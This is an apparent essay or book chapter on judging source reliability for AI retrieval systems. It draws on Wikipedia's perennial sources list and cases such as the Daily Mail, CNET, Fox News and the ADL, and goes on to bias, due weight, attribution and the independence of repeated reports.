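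Anyone may ask for a new discussion if circumstances have changed or they have new evidence or arguments. But only a newer request for comment can overturn an earlier one that is not clearly outdated, and editors may treat repeated attempts to reopen a recent decision as disruptive. The list marks an entry as stale after four calendar years without a noticeboard discussion, although editors normally assume the old rating still holds.

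Reopening a discussion can correct a careless decision. In 2019, editors deprecated a group of outlets associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, including the television channel 112 Ukraine. The following year, somebody pointed out that the participants had never discussed that channel specifically. After a second discussion, editors rated it generally unreliable, found no consensus to deprecate it and removed it from the blacklist.

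### The five classes

| Class | What it means for editors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Normal use in the source's areas of expertise | BBC |
| Marginally reliable | Case-by-case use, because editors disagree or because special conditions apply | Ballotpedia |
| Generally unreliable | Normally no use, and never for information about a living person | CelebrityNetWorth |
| Deprecated | General prohibition, with exceptions such as uncontroversial self-description | Baidu Baike |
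| Blacklisted | No links without a specific exception, usually because of spam | Change.org |

Editors have continued to add to the deprecated class, which now includes Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, and archive.today, which stores copies of web pages.

The five classes reflect several things besides reliability. Wikipedia blacklists sites mainly in response to abuse. Change.org, for example, is on the blacklist because people used Wikipedia to canvass for petitions. A site can also be in more than one class, as Breitbart News is both blacklisted and deprecated. Deprecation depends partly on how often editors cite a source as well as on its history of fabrication, so a fraudulent site that nobody cites might never be deprecated. The marginal class includes sources that editors could not agree about and sources that they agreed were reliable only on certain matters.

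Ratings also depend on how much editors need a source. In 2021, editors narrowly decided against deprecating *China Daily*, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, because they had few other usable sources on Chinese topics. That may have been sensible for an encyclopedia, but a lack of alternatives does not make a newspaper more accurate. If a builder converted the five classes into evenly spaced trust scores, some of those scores would therefore have little to do with error rates.

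The list is an information page, with less standing than a policy or guideline, and is not a register of approved or banned sources. An exceptional claim may need better support even if it comes from a generally reliable newspaper, and a website rated generally unreliable can be an adequate source for its own address. Some entries, such as those for Fox News and the Anti-Defamation League, cover only particular subjects. The written summaries often contain such conditions, so a program that reads only the coloured rating icon will miss them.

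Absence from the list means only that editors have not repeatedly discussed the source. It may be so good or so bad that nobody saw a need to discuss it. Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, found 356 web domains on the list as of September 2021, of which 36 were deprecated and 18 blacklisted. In March 2022, only about a fifth of English Wikipedia's articles cited any of the 356. The county council and the truck-route site would almost certainly be missing from the list.

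### The Daily Mail

In January 2017, the editor Hillbillyholiday opened a request for comment on whether to prohibit the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, as a source. Mayhew (2017), in *Wikipedia ban condemned by Daily Mail*, reported that 58 of 84 editors supported the proposal. The closing statement described the newspaper and its website as generally unreliable, and their use as "generally prohibited, especially when other more reliable sources exist". Editors were also told not to use them to show that a subject deserved an article.

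Many news outlets called Wikipedia's decision on the Daily Mail a ban, but The Signpost reported that some editors objected to the word. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, editors can still technically add a deprecated source, and blocking a source requires blacklisting it. The Outline pointed out in *Wikipedia's ban of the Daily Mail didn't really happen* that the planned filter was not yet in place, so a newcomer would have had no reason to know about the decision.

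Supporters of the proposal accused the Daily Mail of poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication. *What's the Truth, What's the Use?* quotes an editor who accused it of inventing quotations and doctoring pictures, and who linked to examples. The same editor argued that Wikipedia would lose nothing by excluding the newspaper, because other outlets would report anything that really happened, so an event reported only in the Daily Mail probably didn't happen.

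That is a reasonable argument about big news stories, because other newspapers have the means and the motive to follow them up. If none does, that is some evidence against the report. The argument is weaker for a true exclusive. The Wikipedian recalls that the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, reported presidential candidate John Edwards's affair before anyone else had confirmed it. Wikipedia's editors argued over the story until other outlets confirmed it, so caution only delayed a true claim. An encyclopedia can usually wait for confirmation, but an assistant answering a question about today's news may not be able to.

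Opponents argued that the *Mail* was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in earlier decades. One saw no justification for a blanket ban on a mass-circulation newspaper and blamed editors who did not know which sources were appropriate. The *Mail* replied that it and its website had published more than half a million stories in 2016, and that the press regulator had upheld only two complaints of inaccuracy against each. It also dismissed the debate as politically motivated and said that only a tiny share of Wikipedia's registered editors had voted. *The Times* also suspected that editors disliked the *Mail*'s opinions more than its errors.

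The figures in the *Mail*'s reply amount to about one upheld complaint for every 125,000 stories. This understates its error rate, since most errors never lead to a complaint. The editors' examples don't show how often the *Mail* was wrong either, because they came from people looking for failures in an enormous output. They also don't show whether it was wrong much more often than tabloids that editors still allowed, because nobody compared the examples with a similar search through another newspaper. The examples still gave editors a good reason for caution. Invented quotations are more serious evidence than ordinary mistakes, because a publisher willing to invent one quotation may invent others, and readers cannot tell which ones are invented.

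The political objection is hard to assess. Some participants probably did dislike the newspaper's politics, but a biased critic can still present genuine evidence of fabrication. Mayhew also found a message in which Hillbillyholiday, who opened the discussion, wrote of having begun to regret using "Mail-style tactics", including misrepresenting sources. The remark is awkward, although its tone was joking and other editors had supplied evidence of their own. The Wikipedian broadly supported the decision but warned that editors should keep such prohibitions very few and never apply a political test.

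A second request for comment in 2018 reaffirmed the decision, but it did not end the arguments. In *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 280* (2019), an editor reviewing *Mail* citations reported that many thousands remained. Another editor had counted about 900 biographies of living people that cited the newspaper, roughly half the earlier number. By then, the perennial sources list had recorded 37 discussions of the *Mail*, and editors still disagreed about the meaning of "deprecated", a word the 2017 closing statement had not used.

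They also disagreed about sport. Several thought the *Mail* was acceptable for match results, because they knew of no fabrication there. Another asked whether a story about a footballer's fashion line counted as sport. Separate ratings by subject would fit the evidence better than one rating for the whole newspaper, but someone would have to draw the boundaries and defend them in each dispute. Much of the purpose of deprecation is to avoid that work with a simple prohibition.

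The decision did not initially cover *The Mail on Sunday*, which has the same owner but had a separate editorial staff. Editors deprecated it separately in November 2020. A retrieval system that identifies sources by web address would have had difficulty telling the two papers apart, because the *Mail*'s website also carries material from *The Mail on Sunday*.

### CNET's three ratings

CNET, an American technology website, shows how a source's reliability can change while its name and address stay the same. Its entry on the perennial sources list has three parts:

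- *Before October 2020*, editors consider it generally reliable on technology.
- *From October 2020 to October 2022*, they have no consensus. The marketing company Red Ventures had bought the site, and executives pressed staff to write more favourably about advertisers.
- *Since November 2022*, they consider it generally unreliable. In that month, CNET began using an AI tool to produce articles.

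The tool wrote more than 70 articles about personal finance under the byline "CNET Money Staff". After outside pressure, CNET corrected more than half of them. Under the guideline, corrections normally count in a publisher's favour, but these mainly showed how little CNET had checked the articles before publishing them. According to TechSpot's *CNET's AI-generated news experiment leads to Wikipedia downgrading its reliability rating*, CNET's leadership said it had introduced the articles "quietly" rather than "in secret".

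The guideline does not reject a source just for using AI-written text, if somebody checks the text properly. Editors objected to CNET's errors, its lack of disclosure and its wish to attract search traffic. They also applied the new rating to the whole site, although the known errors were in one group of finance articles. That may undervalue a careful phone review, but advertisers had also influenced reviews, and outsiders could not tell which departments still had proper editing.

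Editors lowered CNET's rating in February 2023, about three months after its first AI articles appeared and only after the news sites Futurism and The Verge had exposed them. During those months, anyone who consulted the list would have seen a rating based on CNET's earlier conduct. Ratings that depend on public evidence will always lag in this way, and they can lag behind improvements too. The publisher Ziff Davis bought CNET in August 2024, and according to the list, the reasons for distrusting CNET may no longer apply. Editors held another request for comment in 2025, and CNET was still rated generally unreliable in June of that year.

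The earlier ratings remain because a change in a source does not affect what it had already published. What CNET's new owners did in 2022, for example, did not make a 2015 article less reliable. To apply this rule, a retrieval system needs the article's original publication date, because the date it was last updated or crawled could put it in the wrong period.

In 2024, editors considered extending their distrust to all of Red Ventures' websites. The proposal, in *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 430*, covered ZDNet and Lonely Planet from the dates the company acquired them. It left out sites such as Metacritic that Red Ventures had sold in 2022, partly because the company had not owned them for long. Common ownership is reasonable evidence against a site when the owner caused the problem, but weaker evidence when the site's newsroom controls its own work. Editors rate Check Your Fact,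 a fact-checking site, as generally reliable because its newsroom is independent, even though it belongs to *The Daily Caller*, a deprecated source.

### Whether editors follow the ratings

Baigutanova and colleagues, three of whom worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, studied whether the list changed what editors cite. They examined about 27 million revisions from 2010 to 2020, covering 20,000 random articles and 10,000 of the most viewed, and left out edits by bots. They defined *reference risk* as the proportion of an article's citations that point to deprecated or blacklisted sources. Average reference risk stayed below 1% for the whole period. It began to fall in the random articles in 2018, the year editors created the list, but it had been falling in the popular ones since 2016, so the list cannot have caused the whole decline.

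The researchers studied the effect of individual ratings using a separate record of about 4.2 million citations, with the dates on which editors added and removed them. They compared how long citations to a source survived in the year before Wikipedia deprecated or blacklisted it and in the year after. The median fell from about 146 days to about 45, and the 75th percentile fell by roughly two months.

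Another comparison suggests that the ratings made a difference. Before 2018, 0.95% of articles cited at least one source that editors later deprecated or blacklisted. By March 2022, only 0.17% did. Over the same period, the share of articles citing a site from a well-known outside list of false and misleading news sources stayed at 0.65%. If editors had become more careful about all bad sources, both shares should have fallen. The two lists contain different kinds of site, so this is not a controlled experiment, but it makes a general improvement a less likely explanation.

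The evidence on survival times has some gaps. Baigutanova and colleagues measured a citation's lifespan from its addition to its removal, so citations that were never removed have no measured lifespan. Editors also tend to rate a source while they are arguing about it, and the attention alone could speed up removals. The main analysis leaves out the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* because editors had repeatedly disputed their status, so the median doesn't cover the most famous case.

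Compliance also seems to be uneven. The ten most viewed articles in each subject category contained no deprecated or blacklisted sources, but biographies had some of the highest reference risk, despite the stricter rules for living people. Over the decade, the odds that reference risk fell were 9.6 times as high for a popular article as for a random one. Part of that gap may come from how the study defined improvement, since an article that never cited a bad source could not improve. But popular articles also have more editors watching them, so a bad citation is more likely to go unnoticed on an obscure page.

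Faster removal is evidence that editors act on the ratings, but not that the ratings are correct. If editors deprecated an excellent newspaper by mistake and everyone followed the decision, its citations would disappear just as quickly. Removing a bad citation also doesn't necessarily make an article more accurate. An editor might replace it with a better source, but might also delete a true claim or leave a false one without a source. During the 2019 discussion of the *Daily Mail*, one editor warned that mass removals would lead to many "citation needed" tags and then many deletions, even where nobody doubted the facts.

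Baigutanova and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't show whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. To test the ratings, researchers would have to draw claims at random from sources in each class and check them against records independent of those sources. They would also need to compare claims of similar difficulty, because otherwise a tabloid that prints mostly football scores could appear more reliable than a newspaper that investigates fraud.

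## Bias, reliability and fair weight among views

Wikipedia's rules distinguish bias from unreliability. A biased source is slanted in what it selects and in its tone, whereas an unreliable source gets facts wrong. Editors can easily confuse the two when they dislike a newspaper's politics. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (NPOV means "neutral point of view"), give the example of a government website that publishes only the official view. The site is biased, but it is probably highly reliable about the government's position. Editors may therefore cite biased sources, as long as the article as a whole represents the published views fairly.

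### What a slanted source can still tell a reader

Suppose a hauliers' magazine reports every delay caused by the weight limit on Halvern Bridge and hardly ever mentions the cracks. Everything it prints is true, but its regular readers may come to think that the council lowered the limit for no reason.

Likelihood ratios show where this slant does harm. Say the magazine never invents a defect but reports only 5% of real ones. Readers can trust it when it reports a crack in a bridge, but they learn almost nothing when it reports none, because it would be silent with probability 0.95 if there were a crack and 1 if there weren't. A local newspaper that reports 80% of defects and invents none would be silent about a crack with probability 0.2, so its silence is five times as likely if the bridge is sound as if it is cracked. An assistant that searched only the magazine could safely quote the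 defects it reported but would have no basis for telling a driver that nobody had found a problem.

Claims about totals, trends and causes also depend on which facts a source selects. Forty accurate reports of delays cannot support the claim that the limit has done more harm than good. A biased source can therefore report single facts reliably but draw unreliable conclusions from them.

### Fox News

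In their first major discussion of Fox News, in 2010, Wikipedia editors decided that it was politically biased but generally reliable. In July 2020, a panel of three administrators found no consensus about its reliability on politics and science. They told CNN (2020) that editors who objected to a Fox citation had previously had to argue against it, but that editors who wanted to cite Fox on those two subjects would now have to argue for it. Other subjects were unaffected. Cohen (2020), in *Why Wikipedia Decided to Stop Calling Fox a ‘Reliable’ Source*, attributed the change to the number of misleading, inaccurate and slanted reports, which mixes complaints about reliability with complaints about bias.

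In July 2022, an editor proposed lowering Fox's rating further. The discussion ran to 637,011 bytes, longer than many novels, according to The Signpost's *Discussion report* (2022). Fox stayed in the marginal class, but for a different reason. Editors had failed to agree in 2020. This time they agreed that Fox was not generally reliable, but not that it was generally unreliable, according to the closing statement on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 385*).

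Critics of Fox pointed to failed fact checks, manipulated images and news stories that read like opinion. Defenders replied that every newsroom makes some errors, and that many of the examples came from headlines, which editors already distrust, or from television shows, which the proposal did not cover. One editor wanted evidence that Fox had repeatedly and deliberately published falsehoods, and considered its choice of stories irrelevant because Wikipedia could get the ones Fox left out from other outlets. That reasoning is right for an encyclopedia whose editors read many outlets, but a retrieval system that fetches three passages may never retrieve the missing stories.

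The proposer insisted that the complaint was about false statements, not bias, but some supporters gave other reasons. One voted to deprecate Fox while accepting that its reporting was true, arguing that its sensational treatment was meant to sway readers to the right. Others objected to the work of separating good Fox articles from bad ones, which may be a sensible reason to avoid a source but concerns editors' time rather than how often Fox is wrong. The closing editor observed that the guideline gives very limited guidance on how accurate a source must be, and that this had contributed to the disagreement.

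By June 2024, Wikipedia editors rated Fox generally unreliable on politics and science. The rating does not extend to the local stations that Fox owns. A builder who wanted to copy this would need more than one weight for the same web address and a way to tell what each claim is about. During the 2022 discussion, an editor pointed out that the problem with Fox's science coverage lay in stories about politicized subjects, such as the climate or COVID-19, and not in stories about a space telescope.

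Some commercial raters publish separate scores for bias and reliability. Ad Fontes Media's *Fox News Website Bias and Reliability* puts the site at 11.40 on a bias scale from −42 (left) to +42 (right), and at 33.87 on a reliability scale from 0 to 64. A system that stored both numbers, instead of a single trust score, could use reliability to decide whether to believe a claim and bias to decide whether to look for a second view.

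### The Anti-Defamation League

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and publishes counts of antisemitic incidents. In April 2024, an editor opened a request for comment on it. *Reliable sources/Noticeboard* (2024) records that the editor split the question by topic, expecting that the answers might differ. About 120 editors took part over two months, and they reached three conclusions:

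- On the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, the ADL is generally unreliable. This includes cases where antisemitism and the conflict overlap, such as calling pro-Palestinian activists antisemitic.
- On antisemitism that does not involve Israel or Zionism, it is roughly reliable.
- Its database of hate symbols is reliable for the existence of a symbol and simple facts about it, but not for more complex matters such as the symbol's history.

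An administrator who assessed the first question found substantial evidence that the ADL acted as a pro-Israeli advocacy group and had published misinformation about the conflict without retracting it. Editors also criticised the ADL for conflating criticism of Israel's government with antisemitism, and for changing its method to count some pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents.

The ADL called the decision part of a "campaign to delegitimize" it. According to Israel Hayom (2024), the ADL also said that editors on its side had refuted every claim point by point, and those editors argued that nobody had shown that the ADL's advocacy had led it to make false claims. More than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision. Jonathan Greenblatt, the ADL's chief executive, rejected the separation of topics, saying in Jewish Insider's *Inside the war over Israel at Wikipedia* (2024)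 that he was baffled that people saw no relation between hatred of a Jewish state and hatred of Jewish people. Wikipedia said volunteers had reached the decision after a rigorous review, according to Arab News' *Wikipedia defends decision to declare Anti-Defamation League an unreliable source on Israel-Palestine* (2024).

Advocacy is a form of bias, so it could not justify the rating under Wikipedia's own rules, though the charge of unretracted misinformation could if it was true. The dispute over counting is harder to classify. For example, an organisation might record 500 incidents one year, then widen its definition and record 1,000 the next, including 400 protest slogans that the old definition left out. It could accurately say that it recorded 1,000 incidents under its new definition, but saying that incidents had doubled would be misleading, because under the old definition they rose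 by 20%, from 500 to 600. If the organisation publishes both the change and the breakdown, it has a contestable point of view, and an assistant can report the figure together with the definition. If it hides them, readers will draw a false conclusion about the trend, which is a failure of reliability.

Rating the ADL separately by subject was better than giving the whole organisation one rating. Greenblatt's objection still has some merit, because many disputed incidents involve Israel, and the ADL's figures are least usable for the incidents people argue about most.

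### The charge that the ratings lean left

The Media Research Center, an American conservative group, calls Wikipedia's perennial sources list a blacklist biased against conservative outlets. The Daily Signal column *Biased Wikipedia Hurls Brickbats at Fox and Newsmax* complains that editors recommend CNN, MSNBC and "leftist rags" such as *Mother Jones* while rating many conservative outlets unreliable. The columnist also objects that Wikipedia's article on CNN mentions one defamation settlement more than 50 paragraphs down and leaves out another case. Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger accuses the encyclopedia of an "establishment point of view". In his *Nine Theses on Wikipedia* (2025), he proposed abolishing source blacklists and letting editors cite any outlet where it is relevant, while telling readers how different groups regard it.

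Defenders answer that editors are responding to errors. They can also point to exceptions in both directions. Editors have deprecated the left-wing sites Occupy Democrats, The Grayzone and MintPress News, and rate *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Daily Telegraph* as generally reliable. In 2021, a Wikipedia spokesperson answered Sanger by citing outside studies in which editors held a variety of political views.

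Counting how many conservative and liberal outlets a panel downgrades cannot show whether the panel is prejudiced. Suppose that 40 of 100 conservative outlets and 20 of 100 liberal ones are unreliable. A fair panel would then downgrade twice as many conservative outlets as liberal ones. A prejudiced panel could produce the same totals if 30 outlets on each side were unreliable.

In *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, Yang and Colavizza (2022) started with about 29 million citations in English Wikipedia as of May 2020 and found political scores for the outlets behind 4.9 million of them. The scores were based on the politics of each outlet's Facebook followers and ran from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). The average citation scored −0.51. This liberal lean appeared across all the broad topics and predates the 2020 decision on Fox News.

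Yang and Colavizza then used reliability ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to test whether editors had accepted a liberal lean in order to get more accurate sources. If so, the most reliable cited outlets should have been the most liberal. Instead, sources rated "very high" scored 0.16 more conservative than "mostly factual" ones, and "mixed" sources scored 0.20 more liberal. They concluded that there was no clear relationship between reliability and political lean.

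That counts somewhat against the defence, though the test is weaker than it looks. The model explained under 5% of the variation in political scores. It also included only outlets that editors cited, so any conservative outlets they had rejected for inaccuracy would hardly appear. *The Guardian* receives more than half of the citations to very liberal outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check rates it "mixed" while Wikipedia's editors rate it generally reliable, so this one disputed rating may explain much of the pattern. The study also gives no score for the English-language press as a whole. If that score were also near −0.5, editors would only be reproducing the press's leaning.

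Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu of Harvard Business School counted phrases favoured by Democratic or Republican members of Congress in Wikipedia articles on American politics, and found that early articles leaned Democratic. Johnson and colleagues note that this slant fell steadily over the encyclopedia's first ten years, particularly as editors wrote new articles. A 2024 paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found that articles tended to attach more negative sentiment to public figures on the right than to those on the left.

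A difference in sentiment is a real finding, but it has at least two explanations. Wikipedia asks editors to summarize their sources impartially, and an impartial summary of hostile coverage will sound hostile. The coverage might be hostile because journalists are prejudiced or because the person took bribes.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) avoids part of the problem by comparing two encyclopedias' articles on the same politicians. Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, which is written by AI, to correct Wikipedia's alleged slant. Politicians' ideology explained about 6% of the variation in how favourably Wikipedia portrayed them and about 22% in Grokipedia, which was also more favourable to right-wing politicians. Language models scored the articles, but they have slants of their own, and the scores differed greatly between models. Even so, the comparison suggests that replacing Wikipedia's editors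 with a single company's model would not remove ideology from the encyclopedia.

Together, these studies make it fairly likely that the news Wikipedia cites leans liberal by American standards. They do not measure how much of the lean comes from prejudice among editors and how much from differences in accuracy between outlets. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare editors' ratings of liberal and conservative outlets with the same measured error rate.

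Even a fair rating of sources can change the political mix of an answer. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined which Icelandic news outlets a system cited when it searched the open web, and 57% of the matched references went to outlets whose audiences leaned right. The most heavily flagged outlets tended to have right-leaning, nationalist audiences and little reputation for political independence. Removing them would move the answers left, even if every flag was deserved. The scores for political lean describe the outlets' audiences, not the cited articles, and the study treats them as exploratory.

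### Why agreement among raters leaves the question open

Wikipedia's ratings may be fair, because other raters reach similar verdicts. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023), Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly. This is good evidence that the ratings are not arbitrary, and it means that a builder's choice of rating set may matter less than it seems to.

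Raters can agree closely and still share a political slant. Suppose each rater's score for an outlet is the sum of three unrelated parts: the outlet's reliability, a political preference common to all the raters, and that rater's own random error. If reliability accounts for 80% of the variation in scores and random error for 20%, any two raters' scores will have a correlation of 0.8. If reliability accounts for only 50%, the shared preference for 30% and random error for 20%, the correlation is still 0.8. The correlation measures everything the raters have in common, including any bias. Raters might share a bias because they trained in similar newsrooms or read each other's verdicts.

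Agreement between raters with opposing politics would be better evidence, since they are less likely to share a preference. Different groups of raters do seem to lean in different directions. On the social network X, users can attach explanatory notes to posts, and other users rate the notes' helpfulness. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) found that citing a left-leaning biased source reduced a note's perceived helpfulness by 3.8% on average, compared with 1.5% for a right-leaning one. Because these ratings measure helpfulness rather than accuracy, they don't show a builder which group to believe, but the difference is a reason to check who the raters were before importing their scores.

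### Due weight and false balance

Due weight depends on a view's prominence in reliable published sources, not on its popularity with the public or with editors. *False balance* is the mistake of presenting views as equally well supported when they are not. Suppose three engineering inspections found cracks in Halvern Bridge, and one blogger says the council invented the cracks to keep lorries out. An answer that said "Experts disagree about whether the bridge is cracked" would be false balance, even though it mentions both sides.

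How much weight a view should get depends on the topic. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the belief that the Earth is flat, which does not deserve prominence in an article about the Earth but can have its own article. Similarly, if a resident asks why some people distrust the council's account, the answer should centre on the blogger's theory.

Due weight relies on the source ratings, so any slant in the ratings also distorts the weight given to each view. Suppose ten outlets cover a transport bill, six mainly giving arguments for it and four mainly giving arguments against. Opponents then have 40% of the coverage. If editors reject three of those four outlets as inaccurate, the opponents' share falls to one in seven, about 14%. The editors may be entirely right about the outlets' accuracy, but just as many people still oppose the bill. A system can reduce this error by estimating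 the extent of opposition from other evidence, such as a reliable report of a poll or a parliamentary vote, rather than from the number of approved outlets.

A plain retriever doesn't calculate proportions, so the side that wrote more pages matching the query's wording gets more space. Requiring one passage for each view would create false balance whenever one of the views is marginal.

### Stating a claim or attributing it

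A writer can state a claim as fact ("the bridge is cracked") or attribute it ("the council says the bridge is cracked"). Johnson and colleagues say editors can show bias by stating an opinion as fact, such as calling somebody the greatest, or by presenting a fact as an opinion. Their example of the second is "Scientists believe that the Earth is round," which is true but suggests that others have reason to disagree.

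It makes sense for an AI system to state a claim plainly when reliable sources do not seriously dispute it, and to attribute opinions, contested claims and figures that depend on the source's own definition. Attribution makes a sentence much easier to get right. "The council says the limit is 7.5 tonnes" is true if the council said so, even if the limit is different. But a driver who asks about the limit needs to know what it is, and an answer that attributes everything leaves the driver to judge sources that the system knows more about.

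Conflicting casualty figures make the choice difficult. Imagine a fire in a port warehouse, with five reliable sources:

| Source | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Health ministry, Monday | 41 | Deaths registered by Monday night |
| Two newspapers, Tuesday | 41 | The ministry's figure, repeated |
| News agency, Wednesday | 47 | Bodies in the city's morgues |
| Relief organisation, Wednesday | 58 | Bodies recovered, plus 11 missing people |

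A system that picks the majority figure would write, "The fire killed 41 people." Three of the five sources give that number, but two of them copied it from the third, and the figure is two days old. The reader would get a clear answer with no sign that anyone disputes it.

A balanced pair of claims would read: "The health ministry says 41 people died, but a relief organisation puts the toll at 58." The reader learns that the figures conflict and may well imagine that the government is hiding deaths. The sentence omits the morgue count, along with the dates and the missing people, which together explain most of the difference.

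An attributed range would read, "Reported tolls range from 41, according to the health ministry on Monday, to 58, according to a relief organisation on Wednesday." This is the safest of the three, but it gives no best estimate. Readers may mistake it for a statistical interval that probably contains the true number, when both ends could be too low. The lowest and highest reports set the range, so one careless source reporting 400 would make it useless.

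If the passages state what each figure covers, the system can reconcile them. The relief organisation's 58 includes 11 missing people, and subtracting them leaves 47, which matches the morgue count. A good answer would be: "By Wednesday, 47 people were confirmed dead and 11 were missing, according to a news agency and a relief organisation." The system can do this only if the program that split the reports into chunks kept each figure with its date and definition.

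### Knowledge that nobody has published

Due weight distributes space among published views, so people who rarely publish, or whom others rarely write about, get little space. The philosopher Miranda Fricker (not the Elizabeth Fricker who argued against default trust) gave philosophers terms for this kind of complaint in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). In *testimonial injustice*, a hearer believes a speaker less than the speaker deserves because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. Her main example is the trial in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury refuses to believe a truthful Black defendant. In *hermeneutical injustice*, people struggle to understand or explain their own experience because their society lacks the concepts for it. For example, before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who suffered it could not easily name what had happened to them.

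Likelihood ratios can express the first kind of injustice. Suppose a group's reports on some subject deserve a ratio of 9, but a hearer gives them a ratio of 2. At even prior odds, the hearer believes a true report with 67% confidence when 90% would be right. This wrongs the speaker and leaves the hearer less well informed.

Critics of Wikipedia's rules argue that requiring publication has a similar effect. Yang and Colavizza warn that the sourcing policies may exclude important areas of knowledge, especially from cultures that pass knowledge on through speech. Johnson and colleagues add that some language communities have relatively few sources in their own language. Suppose families along the River Hal have known for generations that Mill Lane floods after a late thaw, but nobody has written it down. Editors are then not allowed to add it to Wikipedia, and a retriever has no text to find.

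The rule applies to everyone, so an editor can follow it without being prejudiced against the families. This differs from Fricker's central case. But an impartial rule can still be unfair when people have unequal access to publishers. If past prejudice kept a group's accounts out of newspapers and archives, a system that relies on those records will continue the exclusion without anyone intending it.

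A common reply is that readers need some way to check. If editors could cite "what local families say", a property developer could invent a family that says the lane never floods, and nobody could tell. Relaxing the rule might therefore hurt the people it was meant to help. This is a strong argument against accepting anonymous reports, but a weaker one against recorded testimony, because an archive could record named residents and publish the interviews for readers to trace. However, somebody must pay for the recording, outsiders may choose what to keep, and some communities don't want all of their knowledge made public.

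Builders can also judge oral accounts by their track record. If residents' memories of floods match the gauge readings for the years when a gauge existed, that is evidence for their accounts of the years before it. A builder could weight a recorded account on that basis, without waiting for a newspaper to repeat it.

Defenders of Wikipedia also point out that leaving something out is not the same as denying it. Readers of an encyclopedia may understand this, but an assistant can easily turn a gap into a denial. If a buyer asks whether Mill Lane floods and the search finds nothing, "there is no record of flooding" sounds reassuring. A more accurate answer is "I found no published records either way," and the assistant can add that people who live there may know.

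## Independent confirmation and repeated claims

A false claim may appear on hundreds of pages because writers copied it from one another, so the number of pages that agree is a poor measure of how many sources have independently confirmed a claim.

Two sources may be independent on one claim but not on another. They are independent on a claim if neither copied it from the other or from a common origin. The truck-route site, for example, might measure a bridge's headroom itself but copy the weight limit from a rival.

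Barnett's *Belief Dependence* counts two opinions about a claim as completely independent if learning one would not change the probability of the other, both assuming the claim is true and assuming it is false. Barnett holds the truth of the claim fixed because reliable sources often agree simply by both being right. For example, two students who each get five out of six yes-or-no questions right, with no copying, will give the same answer 72% of the time.

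### What a second report adds

Suppose three pages report that Halvern Bridge is closed. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the prior odds are even. If the reports are independent, their ratios multiply, and 4 × 4 × 4 gives odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. If two of the pages copied the third, the copies add no evidence, and the odds are 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

A fourth source then says the bridge is open, with a ratio of 9 for that claim. If the first three reports are independent, the odds of closure fall to 64/9, which is still a probability of about 88%. If they are copies of one report, the odds fall to 4/9, or about 31%. A system that mistook the copies for independent reports would tell the driver with some confidence that the bridge was closed, when it was probably open.

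Goldman explains why the copies add nothing. If X has already reported a claim, the likelihood ratio of a matching report from Y is:

P(Y reports it | X reported it, and it is true) / P(Y reports it | X reported it, and it is false)

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If the guru believes a claim, the probability that a follower believes it is 1 whether the claim is true or false. The ratio of these two probabilities is therefore 1, so even a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own belief. The same holds for people who pass on a rumour without checking it.

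Y need not copy everything for this to happen. A newspaper might reprint 40% of the council's notices, choosing them by how much space is left on the page. It would be as likely to reprint a false notice as a true one, so the ratio would be 0.4/0.4, again 1. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector".

Y's report adds evidence only if Y was more likely to agree with X when X was right than when X was wrong. This could be because Y saw the bridge separately, or because Y started from X's report and looked for reasons to doubt it. A source that checks only some of the time still adds some evidence. Suppose two sites are each right 80% of the time when they check for themselves, but half the time the second site copies the first. Once the first has reported a closure, the second will agree with probability 0.9 if the bridge is closed and 0.6 if it is open. Its report therefore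 has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the odds of closure from 4:1 to 6:1, or about 86%. A fully independent report would have raised them to 16:1, or 94%.

A system often can't tell how a page got its information, so it needs a default assumption about whether its sources are independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that listeners may presume independence until they have evidence against it. Goldman replied that people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third party. Shared influence seems even more likely on the web, where copying takes almost no effort.

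### Followers who choose whom to follow

In *When experts disagree* (2007), David Coady rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of counting heads. (He is not the C. A. J. Coady who argued against reductionism.) *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, explains his main objection with the example of a weather forecaster. People who repeat the forecaster's predictions may know nothing about meteorology but still be good judges of meteorologists. If sensible people rely on this forecaster, that is some evidence of the forecaster's reliability.

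This can make a copy valuable. The unknown site in the earlier discussion of testimony was equally likely to be a good source, with a ratio of 9, or a useless one, with a ratio of 1. Its report raised belief from 50% to 70%. Suppose a newspaper repeats all reports from good sites and none from useless ones. When it repeats this report, the system learns that the site is good, and belief rises to 90%, even though the newspaper did not check the bridge itself.

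Goldman's formula gives the same answer if its probabilities include the listener's uncertainty about the site. Good sites make up a larger share of the sites that report true claims than of the sites that report false ones, so the newspaper is more likely to repeat a true claim. Coady's objection therefore seems to show that some followers do discriminate between true and false claims. The objection doesn't apply to a page that copies whatever ranks first in a search.

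Jennifer Lackey goes further, arguing that no account of dependence supports the usual principle that wholly dependent opinions add nothing. As Barnett reports her argument, a student who copies a classmate's answer may have double-checked it or considered whether the classmate is reliable. Either would give an onlooker more reason to trust the answer. A student who copies blindly adds nothing, but Lackey attributes this to irrationality rather than dependence.

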